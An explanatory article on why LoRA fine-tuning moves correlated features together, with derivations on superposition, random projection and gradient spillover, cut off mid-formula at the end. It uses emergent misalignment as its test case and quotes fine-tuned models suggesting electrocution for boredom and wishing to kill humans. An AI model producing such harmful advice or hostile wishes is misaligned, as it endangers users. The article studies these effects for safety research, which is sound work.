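# Feature entanglement in low-rank fine-tuning: why correlated features move together and what this means for targeted edits

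## What are features, superposition and low-rank updates?

Feature entanglement means that changing one property a neural network represents also changes others. It causes trouble mainly in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished language model further on a small set of examples to add a skill or remove unwanted behaviour. A common way to do this with little compute is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds a small trained matrix to some of them. This update often changes behaviour unrelated to the examples. For instance, after researchers trained models on insecure code, the models gave harmful advice about money and marriage.

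### Activations and feature directions

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Because every layer works on the same total, later layers can use what earlier layers added.

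A feature is a property of the input or of the planned output that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this is insecure code". The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

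Here $h$ is the activation, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that we should expect this because most of the computation in a layer is linear, so a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if an earlier layer has stored it as a direction. Older evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis has known exceptions, such as the months of the year, which lie on a circle in real models.

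### Superposition

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap somewhat, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

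Elhage and colleagues show this in a small network that compresses five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them, so each feature can be drawn as a direction in a plane. When the features are active most of the time, the trained network represents the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

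The effect of fine-tuning one feature depends on which features are next to it. Suppose a model represents six features in two dimensions, and the features form three pairs whose members always occur together. Training arranges them as a regular hexagon with partners side by side. Neighbours are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so a push along one feature has half as much effect along its neighbour. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) builds on this picture of two neurons and six features.

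In the toy models, training puts features that occur together at right angles when there is room. The side-by-side arrangement in the hexagon is only second best. With two groups of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the features within a group hardly overlapped. On that evidence alone, one might expect co-occurring features to be the least entangled.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia, using about 1.6 million passages. When they gave it only 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. With 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in language model training. The overlap was useful because words such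 as "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so one helps to reconstruct the other. The network stores lists of words and is not a language model, but it reproduces the clusters that researchers find in language models, which the older toy models do not.

### Sparse autoencoders

A model does not come with a list of its feature directions. The standard tool for finding candidates is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It has an encoder and a decoder:

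$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $f$, with the function $\sigma$ setting most entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from what is left. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, the sparsity penalty, penalises the use of many entries at once. (Some newer SAEs simply keep the few largest entries.) The dictionaries are big. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained one with 2.1 million entries on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

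An SAE feature is one entry of this dictionary, together with its direction, a column of $W_{dec}$. The direction helps reconstruct activations using few active entries, but training doesn't guarantee that the model itself uses it. A person or another language model later labels the feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and the label can fit loosely. Minegishi and colleagues searched a small Google model, Gemma-2 2B, for the SAE features whose activity best separated insecure from secure code. The labels of these features included file paths, user permissions and, in one case, measurements in scientific experiments. None of them amounts to "this is insecure code", so relying on such labels to choose an edit carries their errors into the edit.

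Steering is a stricter test than reading labels. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Low-rank adaptation

A layer contains several weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector. Full fine-tuning may change every number in them. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, freezes the original matrix $W$ and replaces it in use by

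$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. At the start, $A$ holds random numbers and $B$ holds zeros, so the model begins unchanged.

Writing the product out shows what the adapter can do:

$$BAx = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot x)$$

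Each row $a_i$ of $A$ is a read direction, and that part of the adapter fires more strongly the more the input points along it. Each column $b_i$ of $B$ is a write direction, which the adapter adds to the output. However long training runs, the adapter can only change the layer's output within the span of its $r$ write directions. $A$ and $B$ do not seem to matter equally. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes a variant that keeps $A$ at its random starting values, trains only $B$, and still performs well.

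In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, an activation has 12,288 numbers. The query matrix in one layer, which helps move information between tokens, is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million weights. A rank-4 adapter for this matrix has 2 × 4 × 12,288 = 98,304 weights, fewer than one for every 1,500 in the matrix. When Hu and colleagues added such adapters to only the query and value matrices, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

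Earlier work had found that a pretrained model can still learn a task efficiently when training is confined to a small random subspace of its weights. Building on this, Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change in weights a task requires also has a low "intrinsic rank", and their results fit this. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two could suffice. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the smaller model RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trained parameters and 86.4 when all 125 million were trained.

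But these scores measure only performance on the task the model was learning, so they would not show a change in its politics or medical advice. A rank-one update can also change more than one feature, because in superposition a single write direction overlaps with many features.

### Three senses of entanglement

The word "entangled" covers three situations, and they call for different remedies.

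One is geometric. The directions of two features overlap, so a push along one is partly a push along the other.

Features can also move together because they occur together in the fine-tuning data. Every example in an insecure-code dataset contains insecure code, but also Python, a user who wants help and an assistant that does not disclose the flaw. The training loss does not distinguish the feature the developer meant to train from the others, so training can strengthen all of them. Forcing their directions apart would not prevent this, because it can happen even when the directions are orthogonal.

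Editing one feature can also change several behaviors because later layers share that feature. Suppose a model has a feature for "the speaker means harm", and later layers use it to produce advice about medicine, money and politics. Changing that feature changes all three kinds of advice, even though the edit affected no other feature in its layer and the later layers work as before.

These are hard to separate in practice because one can cause another. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that careless code and abusive language often appear together on informal web forums, and that pretraining therefore placed their directions close to each other. On this account, co-occurrence makes the features move together by making their directions overlap. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition and did not measure it.

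### Targeted edits and side effects

A targeted edit is a change to a model meant to alter one behaviour and leave the rest as it was. A side effect is a measured change in a behaviour or ability that the edit was not meant to change. Spillover is a change in an internal feature that the training data did not target. Spillover can occur without a side effect, because a feature can shift without altering any answer that anyone checks.

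The simplest way to look for side effects is to run ability benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use three: school science questions, grade-school arithmetic, and instructions that a program can check were followed. They flag a model if its average score drops by more than five percentage points while its misbehaviour rises, because a loss of ability can look like worse behaviour.

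Benchmarks of this kind miss changes in attitude or honesty. To measure those, researchers ask the model open questions and have another language model score the answers, but these scores are noisy. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, scored 200 answers by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.60 between their scores and the judge model's. That is tolerable for an average over thousands of answers but poor for any single answer.

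It is also possible to skip the questions and measure the distance from the original model. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and the edited model give to each possible next token $t$. Averaged over ordinary text, it is zero if nothing has changed. It can pick up changes that nobody thought to ask about, but it cannot tell a harmful change from a harmless one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a more pointed comparison: how far fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of a fixed bad answer relative to a good answer to the same question. For three models that had learned from bad medical, financial and sports advice, nine of ten validation pairs shifted towards the bad answer each time.

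Whatever the measure, it needs a control, because any fine-tuning changes something. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers. They also correct for where each behaviour started, dividing the rise in its rate by the room left above the original rate:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{after} - r_{before}}{1 - r_{before}}$$

A behaviour that goes from 60% to 77% of answers gets a shift of about 0.43, which sounds larger than the raw change of 17 percentage points. This matters when reading the deception results, where base rates were between 46% and 70%.

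### Emergent misalignment as the test case

The standard test case for side effects of this kind is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported it in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the resulting model suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom. When the researchers asked for its wish, its answer was to be able to kill humans who were dangerous to it. Most of its answers, however, were unremarkable.

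By convention, a judge model, usually GPT-4o, scores each answer from 0 to 100 on coherence and on alignment with human values. Answers that score below 50 on coherence are excluded, and the rest count as misaligned if they score below 30 on alignment. A model partly broken by fine-tuning is therefore scored only on the answers that are still coherent. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent answers from one model, Qwen3-8B, fell by 26.5 percentage points.

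The reported misalignment rate for GPT-4o was 20% on eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers chose those questions after the fact because they had elicited interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate of how often misalignment occurs. The amount of data also mattered. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that 500 distinct examples produced little misalignment.

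The misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code seems to depend on the assistant harming a user who does not know it. In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code produced no misalignment, and fine-tuning on an "educational" version of the insecure code data produced almost none. One of the researchers describes the educational version in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. In it, the user asks for insecure code and gives a reason for wanting it, and the model still learns to write insecure code. So the simplest geometric explanation, that the direction for insecure code happens to lie near a direction for malice, cannot be complete, because then both the original and the educational data should cause misalignment.

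A model trained to stop refusing harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model did, so a loss of refusals does not explain the effect either.

Insecure code is one of many triggers of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues also produced it with incorrect advice in eight domains, including health and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Bad advice is a stronger trigger than insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports misalignment rates between 26.8% and 34.5% on 168 prompts outside the training domain.

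Insecure code produces the effect less reliably in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tried twelve open models with the original LoRA settings, a rank of 32 and an $\alpha$ of 64. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code and repeated the runs with a second random seed. Only two of the twelve models showed the effect with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models of up to 70 billion parameters and found an average rate of 0.00 for insecure code on the original eight questions. They still measured a shift of 0.18 in discrimination on their wider battery of 3,202 items.

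Minegishi and colleagues' results seem to contradict the pattern of misalignment increasing with model size. After training on insecure code, Gemma-2 2B gave 97 misaligned answers and the 27-billion-parameter version gave only 6. But the 2B model also gave 56 after training on *secure* code, so more than half of its misaligned answers may have little to do with the code being insecure. A control is meant to separate out such effects.

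The form of the data matters too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect and found it highly sensitive to superficial traits of the dataset. When they controlled for answer length, the rapid recovery that others had reported after a little training on good examples largely vanished.

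## Why does one low-rank update move several features at once?

The formula for a LoRA adapter already contains most of the answer. For an input $x$, the adapter adds this vector to the layer's output:

$$\Delta h(x) = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} b_k\,(a_k\cdot x)$$

To find out what this does to feature $j$, take the feature's readout, $d_j\cdot h$, which is what a later layer gets if it looks for the feature in one linear step. The readout changes by

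$$\Delta s_j(x) = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} (d_j\cdot b_k)\,(a_k\cdot x)$$

This is the same sum with the vector $b_k$ replaced by the number $d_j\cdot b_k$. Each term multiplies $a_k\cdot x$, which depends on the input but not the feature, by $d_j\cdot b_k$, which depends on the feature but not the input. So the read directions $a_k$ determine when the adapter acts, and the write directions $b_k$ determine which features it then moves.

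(The formula is exact for a matrix that writes straight into the residual stream, such as the last one in a layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. For query and value matrices, attention comes in between and the algebra gets messier, but the simple case is enough to show the mechanism.)

With rank 1 there is only one term, and when we divide one feature's change by another's, the input cancels:

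$$\frac{\Delta s_i(x)}{\Delta s_j(x)} = \frac{d_i\cdot b}{d_j\cdot b}$$

If a rank-one adapter raises the features "this is insecure code" by 1 and "the speaker means harm" by 0.3 on one prompt, it moves them in the ratio 10 to 3 on every prompt. The size and sign of the shifts depend on the prompt, but the adapter cannot move one feature without the other.

A higher rank gives the adapter more patterns to mix, one for each write direction. At rank 32, the 32 numbers $a_k\cdot x$ determine the change in every feature, however many features the model has, so the changes all lie in a space of at most 32 dimensions. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) suggests that the change in activations can have an effective rank well above $r$. This is possible further on in the model, where the effects of many adapters and nonlinear steps have accumulated, but not at the output of a single adapted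 matrix, where everything the adapter adds is a combination of the $r$ columns of $B$.

In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) describe standard LoRA as leaving the contributions of features "entangled within the same update". They split the adapter into groups that an instruction can turn up or down. They assert the entanglement without deriving it. The formula partly supports their claim, because features that share a write direction move together. But splitting the adapter does not remove the overlap between a group's write directions and the features outside that group.

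### Writing along overlapping directions

Take three features in two dimensions, with directions $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and $d_3=(-0.8,0.6)$. All three have length 1. Suppose a developer wants to raise feature 1 by one unit and leave the others alone. The obvious choice is to write along $d_1$, but there are alternatives that spare one of the other two:

| Write direction | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum of squared unwanted changes |
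|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.00 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | −1.25 | 1.56 |
| (1, 1.33) | 1 | 1.67 | 0 | 2.78 |

A write that moves feature 2 less moves feature 3 more, and vice versa. To leave both unchanged, the write must be orthogonal to both $d_2$ and $d_3$. Those two directions span the plane, so only the zero vector qualifies, and it would not move feature 1 either.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If the directions of the other features span the space, any nonzero vector added to the activation changes at least one of those features. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so their directions usually do span the space. The argument applies to adapters of any rank and to full fine-tuning, because each adds one vector to the activation for each input.

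In $n$ dimensions, a write can move the target while leaving up to $n-1$ chosen features unchanged, as long as the target is not a linear combination of them. Null-space projection uses this fact, but protecting features requires a longer write. If $\theta$ is the angle between the target and the space spanned by the protected features, the write needs a length of at least $1/\sin\theta$ to move the target by one unit. In the example, protecting feature 2 requires a length of 1.25. Unprotected features may then move more than they would have without this protection.

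How much unwanted change should we expect in a real model? If $m$ directions of length 1 cover $n$ dimensions evenly, a unit write along one of them changes the others by amounts whose squares add up to

$$\frac{m}{n}-1$$

For the hexagon of six features in two dimensions, $6/2-1=2$, which matches the sum of its overlaps. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives figures for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The model computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from an activation of 4,096 numbers, and each token has its own direction. If those directions had equal length and covered the space evenly (they don't quite), the sum would be about 30. A typical token would move by only 0.015, but with so many tokens, the total squared change would be thirty times the intended one.

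Sparsity normally keeps interference low. According to the same paper, an attacker can get around this by constructing inputs that activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. An adapter also gets around it, because whenever its read directions fire, its write moves the readout of every overlapping feature, including those that were at zero.

### Reading features that always occur together

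The overlap described so far is on the output side. Features can also become entangled on the input side when they co-occur in the training data, even if they don't overlap at all.

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the directions of two input features, at right angles and of length 1. Say $u_1$ stands for "this is Python" and $u_2$ for "this code has a security flaw". If every training example contains both at equal strength, every input is $x = u_1+u_2$, leaving aside whatever varies between examples. The gradient of the loss with respect to a read direction is

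$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k} \propto (b_k\cdot g)\,x$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output. Every training step therefore changes $a_k$ by some multiple of $u_1+u_2$. Ignoring its random starting value, the learned read direction is $c(u_1+u_2)$ for some number $c$. An input with both features gets a response of $2c$, and an input with only one of them gets $c$. So harmless Python triggers half of the response that the adapter learned for insecure Python.

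When $N$ equally strong features always occur together, each one alone triggers $1/N$ of the response, but a new input rarely contains just one. Suppose that ten such features accompany every training example, and that eight of them belong to the chat format, such as a user's turn, a request for help and the start of an assistant's answer. A question about marriage in the same format contains those eight and triggers 80% of the response. This is one simple way that training on code can affect answers that have nothing to do with code.

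Better data can remove this kind of entanglement. If the training set also contains secure Python with the original model's answers as targets, the read direction must give zero for $u_1$ and the full response for $u_1+u_2$. $u_2$ is the only direction in their plane that does both.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, make a stronger claim, which is that fine-tuning can merge the features themselves. When two features always occur together, the model has two ways to stop them from interfering. It can turn their directions to right angles, or it can replace both with their normalised sum,

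$$\frac{f_1+f_2}{\lVert f_1+f_2\rVert}$$

Merging $f_1$ and $f_2$ loses almost nothing on the training data and frees a direction, which reduces interference with the remaining features. They argue that merging is better when space is short. However, it causes errors later, when an input contains $f_1$ alone. The merged direction represents that input as $(f_1+f_2)/2$, so $f_1$ drops to half strength and $f_2$ appears at half strength although it is absent. When $N$ features are merged, an input containing only one of them activates all of them at $1/N$ strength.

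The factor of one half is the same as on the read side, but the two claims differ. Chen and colleagues base their argument on toy models trained to reconstruct their own features, while fine-tuning trains a language model to predict tokens. It is also unclear how far the features could merge under LoRA, because the original weights stay frozen and still carry both features through the layer. For an adapter, it is safer to conclude that half the response applies to what the adapter adds.

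The read and write effects multiply. If a prompt triggers half of the trained response and a feature's overlap with the write direction is 0.6, the feature moves 0.3 times as far as the target moved on the training data.

### What the random start of A adds

Any trained weight matrix can show these two effects. Low rank adds a third, because all of an adapter's inputs at first pass through a small random matrix.

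Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. One step of full fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by $-\eta G$. In LoRA, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$. (This leaves out the factor $\alpha/r$, which only rescales the steps.) At the start $B$ is zero, so the gradient for $A$ is zero too, and the first step changes only $B$:

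$$B = -\eta\,GA^\top, \qquad \Delta W = BA = -\eta\,G\,A^\top A$$

LoRA thus makes the same step as full fine-tuning, but multiplied by $A^\top A$. If the entries of $A$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/r$, this matrix equals the identity on average, but any particular draw differs from it.

Suppose the first training example has the input $u$, of length 1, and the gradient $g$ at the output, so that $G=gu^\top$. Now give the layer an unrelated input $v$, also of length 1 and at right angles to $u$. After a step of full fine-tuning, the output for $v$ changes by $-\eta\,g\,(u\cdot v)=0$. After a step of LoRA, it changes by

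$$\Delta W\,v = -\eta\,g\,(Au\cdot Av)$$

Both $Au$ and $Av$ are lists of $r$ random numbers with variance $1/r$. Their dot product is a sum of $r$ products, each with variance $1/r^2$, so it has mean zero and variance $1/r$. Its typical size is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt r}$$

compared with an average of 1 for the trained input $u$ itself. Two inputs with nothing in common look to the adapter as if they overlapped by about 0.5 at rank 4, 0.25 at rank 16 and 0.125 at rank 64. At rank 1, the unrelated input triggers a response of the same typical size as the trained one. The width of the layer does not help. Two random directions among GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions overlap by about 0.009, yet an adapter of rank 16 responds as if the overlap were 0.25.

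This agrees with the published analysis. Hao, Cao and Mou (2024), in *FLORA*, showed that with a small learning rate the change in $B$ dominates, so a whole LoRA run is approximately the sum of the full gradients, each multiplied by $A^\top A$. They describe this as compressing the gradient with a random projection and then decompressing it. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2024), in *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*, write the same step as the true gradient plus a noise term:

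$$G\,A^\top A = G + G\,(A^\top A - I)$$

They find that the noise approaches a normal distribution for a wide layer. Its variance on a coordinate perpendicular to a unit input is $1/r$, as in the calculation above. Their decomposition is exact if $A$ stays frozen.

A typical pair of directions has an overlap of $1/\sqrt r$, but some pairs will overlap much more. Hao and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound, in which the rank has to grow like $\log m/\epsilon^2$ to keep every accidental overlap among $m$ input coordinates below $\epsilon$. (The printed theorem gives the entries of $A$ a variance of 1, but it needs $1/r$.) They present the bound as good news because the logarithm grows slowly with the layer's width. For side effects, the $\epsilon^2$ is the bigger problem, because even a *typical* overlap of 0.1 requires a rank of 100.

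However, developers usually adapt many matrices at once, each with its own random $A$. If 32 adapters contributed equally to some behaviour and their effects simply added up, the accidental parts would partly cancel, and 0.25 would shrink to about 0.04. The accidental overlap also has a random sign, so on half of all unrelated inputs the adapter pushes the output opposite to the direction it learned. Random projection therefore predicts small, scattered side effects that change with the random seed, which makes it a poor explanation for a model that turns consistently malicious.

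Some evidence suggests that a fixed random projection hurts performance in practice. In a pilot study, Hao and colleagues trained a small image classifier with a rank-8 adapter on its first layer. Training only $B$ performed about as well as ordinary LoRA, and drawing a new random projection at every step brought performance close to that of full training. Redrawing lets the mean-zero error average out, whereas a LoRA adapter keeps the projection it started with. But redrawing also removes the limit on the total rank of the change, so averaging may not be the whole reason for the improvement.

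Malekmohammadi and Farnadi studied privacy by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model, on the Enron emails and testing how well an attacker could tell whether a given text was in the training set. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.876 after full fine-tuning, 0.757 after rank-16 LoRA and 0.614 when $A$ was also frozen. One would expect this order if noise from $A$ blurs what the model learns from each example. But the models where the attacker scored lower also fitted the data less well, which alone would make them leak less.

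### What happens once A trains

After the first step $B$ is no longer zero, so $A$ begins to change as well. The example with a single training input $u$ shows what this does. The gradient for $A$ is $B^\top g u^\top$, so every step adds a multiple of $u^\top$ to the rows of $A$. The response to $u$ grows. But because $v$ is at right angles to $u$, the product $Av$ keeps its random starting value for the whole of training. If training multiplies $Au$ by a factor of $1+s$, the accidental response, relative to the trained one, falls to about

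$$\frac{1}{(1+s)\sqrt r}$$

At rank 16, it drops from 0.25 to 0.125 once $Au$ has doubled. So training makes the learned part of $A$ stronger than the random part, but the random part remains unless weight decay slowly shrinks it.

Theoretical results show that the learned part can become dominant. In *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025) proved two results for LoRA in a linear model. The write directions stay within the output directions of the first full gradient throughout training, and the read directions, which start out random, rotate towards that gradient's main input directions. The second result requires very small starting values in $A$, and the rotation takes longer in wider layers. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) describes a similar early alignment with the first gradient, and notes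 that the approximation behind it becomes less accurate as the adapter's weights grow.

In practice, $A$ seems to move much less than this. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on several tasks and compared the trained matrices. Runs that started from the same random $A$ ended with similar $A$ matrices even when the tasks differed, while runs that started from different ones ended with different $A$ matrices even on the same task. The similarity of the trained $B$ matrices depended on the task instead. So in ordinary LoRA runs, the read directions stay close to their random starting values.

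Zhu and colleagues give a reason why LoRA works so well despite these accidental overlaps. If the training inputs vary in at most $r$ dimensions, then for any trained adapter and almost any random $A$, there is a matrix $B$ that gives exactly the same outputs as that adapter on those inputs. $B$ can correct for any overlap $A$ creates between them, and doing so lowers the training loss. But training doesn't correct the response to input directions that never occur in the training data. A benchmark for the trained task would therefore show no damage, while the accidental overlaps would remain in the inputs that matter for side effects.

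How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on the rank, which explains why two theoretical results only seem to contradict the account above. Both compare the two methods by their kernels, which measure how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for another. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) concludes that the two kernels are probably close. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) finds that in a linear model they differ, with high probability, only by a constant factor on one component. The first result relies on the fact that random projections approximately preserve dot products, with an error of about $1/\sqrt r$ for inputs of length 1. At rank 16, that error is about 0.25, which is small next to the response to a similar input but makes up the entire response to an unrelated input, where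 the response should be zero. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) makes a related point about performance: how closely LoRA follows full fine-tuning depends on whether $A^\top A$ happens to preserve the main directions of the update.

### Gradient spillover

Minegishi and colleagues give a short derivation of emergent misalignment from superposition, and call the effect gradient spillover. Fine-tuning on insecure code, they say, pushes the activation along the direction of the insecure-code feature:

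$$\Delta h \approx c\,d_{insecure}$$

where $c$ is some number. The activity of any other feature $j$ then changes by

$$\Delta f_j = d_j\cdot\Delta h \approx c\,(d_j\cdot d_{insecure})$$

For directions of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. A push of strength 2 along the insecure-code direction raises a harmful feature by 0.4 if the cosine between the two is 0.2, and lowers it by 0.4 if the cosine is −0.2. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) independently raises the same concern, and adds that the overlap is hard to measure in realistic data because nobody knows the full set of features.

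The derivation is correct under its assumptions, which are strong. It treats the change in an SAE feature as a dot product with $d_j$. This requires the SAE's encoder and decoder to use the same directions, and it omits the function $\sigma$, which sets most entries to zero. An SAE with a separate encoder can distinguish features better. In the two-dimensional example, an encoder that measures feature 1 along $(1,-0.75)$ does not respond to feature 2, though it responds more to feature 3. The derivation also covers only one layer and assumes that one SAE dictionary describes the model equally well before and after fine-tuning.

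A more serious omission is the input. Fine-tuning changes weights, and the resulting change in an activation depends on the prompt. With $b=d_{insecure}$, the rank-one LoRA formula gives

$$\Delta s_j(x) = \alpha\,(d_j\cdot d_{insecure})\,(a\cdot x)$$

Gradient spillover is the write half of this formula, with the read half treated as a constant, so on its own it predicts the same push towards harm on every prompt. It cannot explain why the push affects the answer to a question about marriage, or why most of the misaligned GPT-4o's answers were unremarkable. It also doesn't depend on the update being low-rank, so it applies equally to full fine-tuning.

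The derivation further assumes that the data push along a single feature, so it cannot explain why the educational version of the insecure-code data caused almost no misalignment. The obvious repair is to let the data push along several features at once:

$$\Delta f_j \approx \sum_i c_i\,(d_j\cdot d_i)$$

Suppose a harmful feature has a cosine of 0.05 with "insecure code" and 0.4 with "deceiving the user". The original data push along both with strength 1, which raises the harmful feature by 0.45. The educational data push along the first only, which raises it by 0.05. The geometric account can fit the control experiment with made-up numbers like these, but then which features the training data contain explains most of the result. Minegishi and colleagues' evidence is a correlation between overlap and misalignment, which does not separate the effect of the data from the effect of geometry.

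### Thresholds and later layers

A change in a readout matters only if later layers respond to it, and their response is nonlinear. Suppose a harmful feature overlaps with the trained one by 0.2, and a neuron detects the harmful feature by subtracting a threshold of 0.3 from its readout and setting negative results to zero. A push of strength 1 raises the readout to 0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. At strength 2 the readout is 0.4 and the neuron outputs 0.1, and at strength 3 it outputs 0.3. A side effect can therefore be absent early in training and then grow quickly.

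The threshold doesn't block the push when the feature is already active. If the readout is 0.5 before the push, the push adds the full 0.2. So we should expect spillover to appear first on prompts that already bring the model close to the unwanted behaviour.

Thresholds may not protect the features that overlap most. In the standard picture of superposition, interference is noise, and networks use thresholds to filter it out. In the clusters of correlated words that Prieto and colleagues found, however, the interference adds to the signal, so a linear readout works without filtering. Weight decay favours this arrangement because its weights are much smaller. Filtering requires a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so 10,000 features have a total squared weight of about 10,000, compared with only 200 for the linear solution in 200 dimensions. If language models store clusters of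 related features like this, the features with the largest overlaps have no threshold between them.

Normalisation also affects features at right angles to the write. Most transformers rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer uses it. If the activation has length 10 and an adapter adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the length becomes 11.2. Rescaling then makes every existing feature about 11% weaker.

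At the end of the network, a change has to be large enough to affect the choice of token. Chen and colleagues describe this as a margin. If the correct token leads a competitor by a margin $M$ in score, and the change in the final activation is $\delta h$, the competitor wins only if

$$(w_{competitor}-w_{correct})\cdot\delta h \ge M$$

where the $w$ are the directions from which the model computes the two tokens' scores. A shift of 0.5 does nothing to a lead of 2 but overturns a lead of 0.3. They add that the shift is not random. It comes from the features that fine-tuning strengthened, so it keeps pushing towards tokens that share those features.

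The margin rule applies only when the model always picks the top token. Chatbots usually sample instead, so no margin is safe. If the score difference shifts by 0.5 toward a competing token, that token's odds against the top token are multiplied by 1.65, whatever the lead was. Each chosen token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so one unlucky choice early in an answer can shape the rest of it.

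Later computation can cancel small errors or magnify them, and you can't tell which from their size alone. In *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) give an example in which three steps contribute to a result with weights 1, −2 and 1. If each step is off by 0.1 in the same direction, the final error is $0.1-0.2+0.1=0$. If the middle step is off in the opposite direction, the final error is 0.4. In their example, a change that lowers the average squared error of the individual steps from 1 to 5/6 raises the average squared error of the final result from 6 to 9. They study models that share components between layers, not LoRA, but the same arithmetic applies to LoRA.

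Nonlinear steps can also mix changes that were separate. Let two updates shift the inputs of a layer's neurons by $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. Expanding the neurons' activation function $\sigma$ to second order, Chen and colleagues find a term

$$\sigma''(z)\,(\delta_A\odot\delta_B)$$

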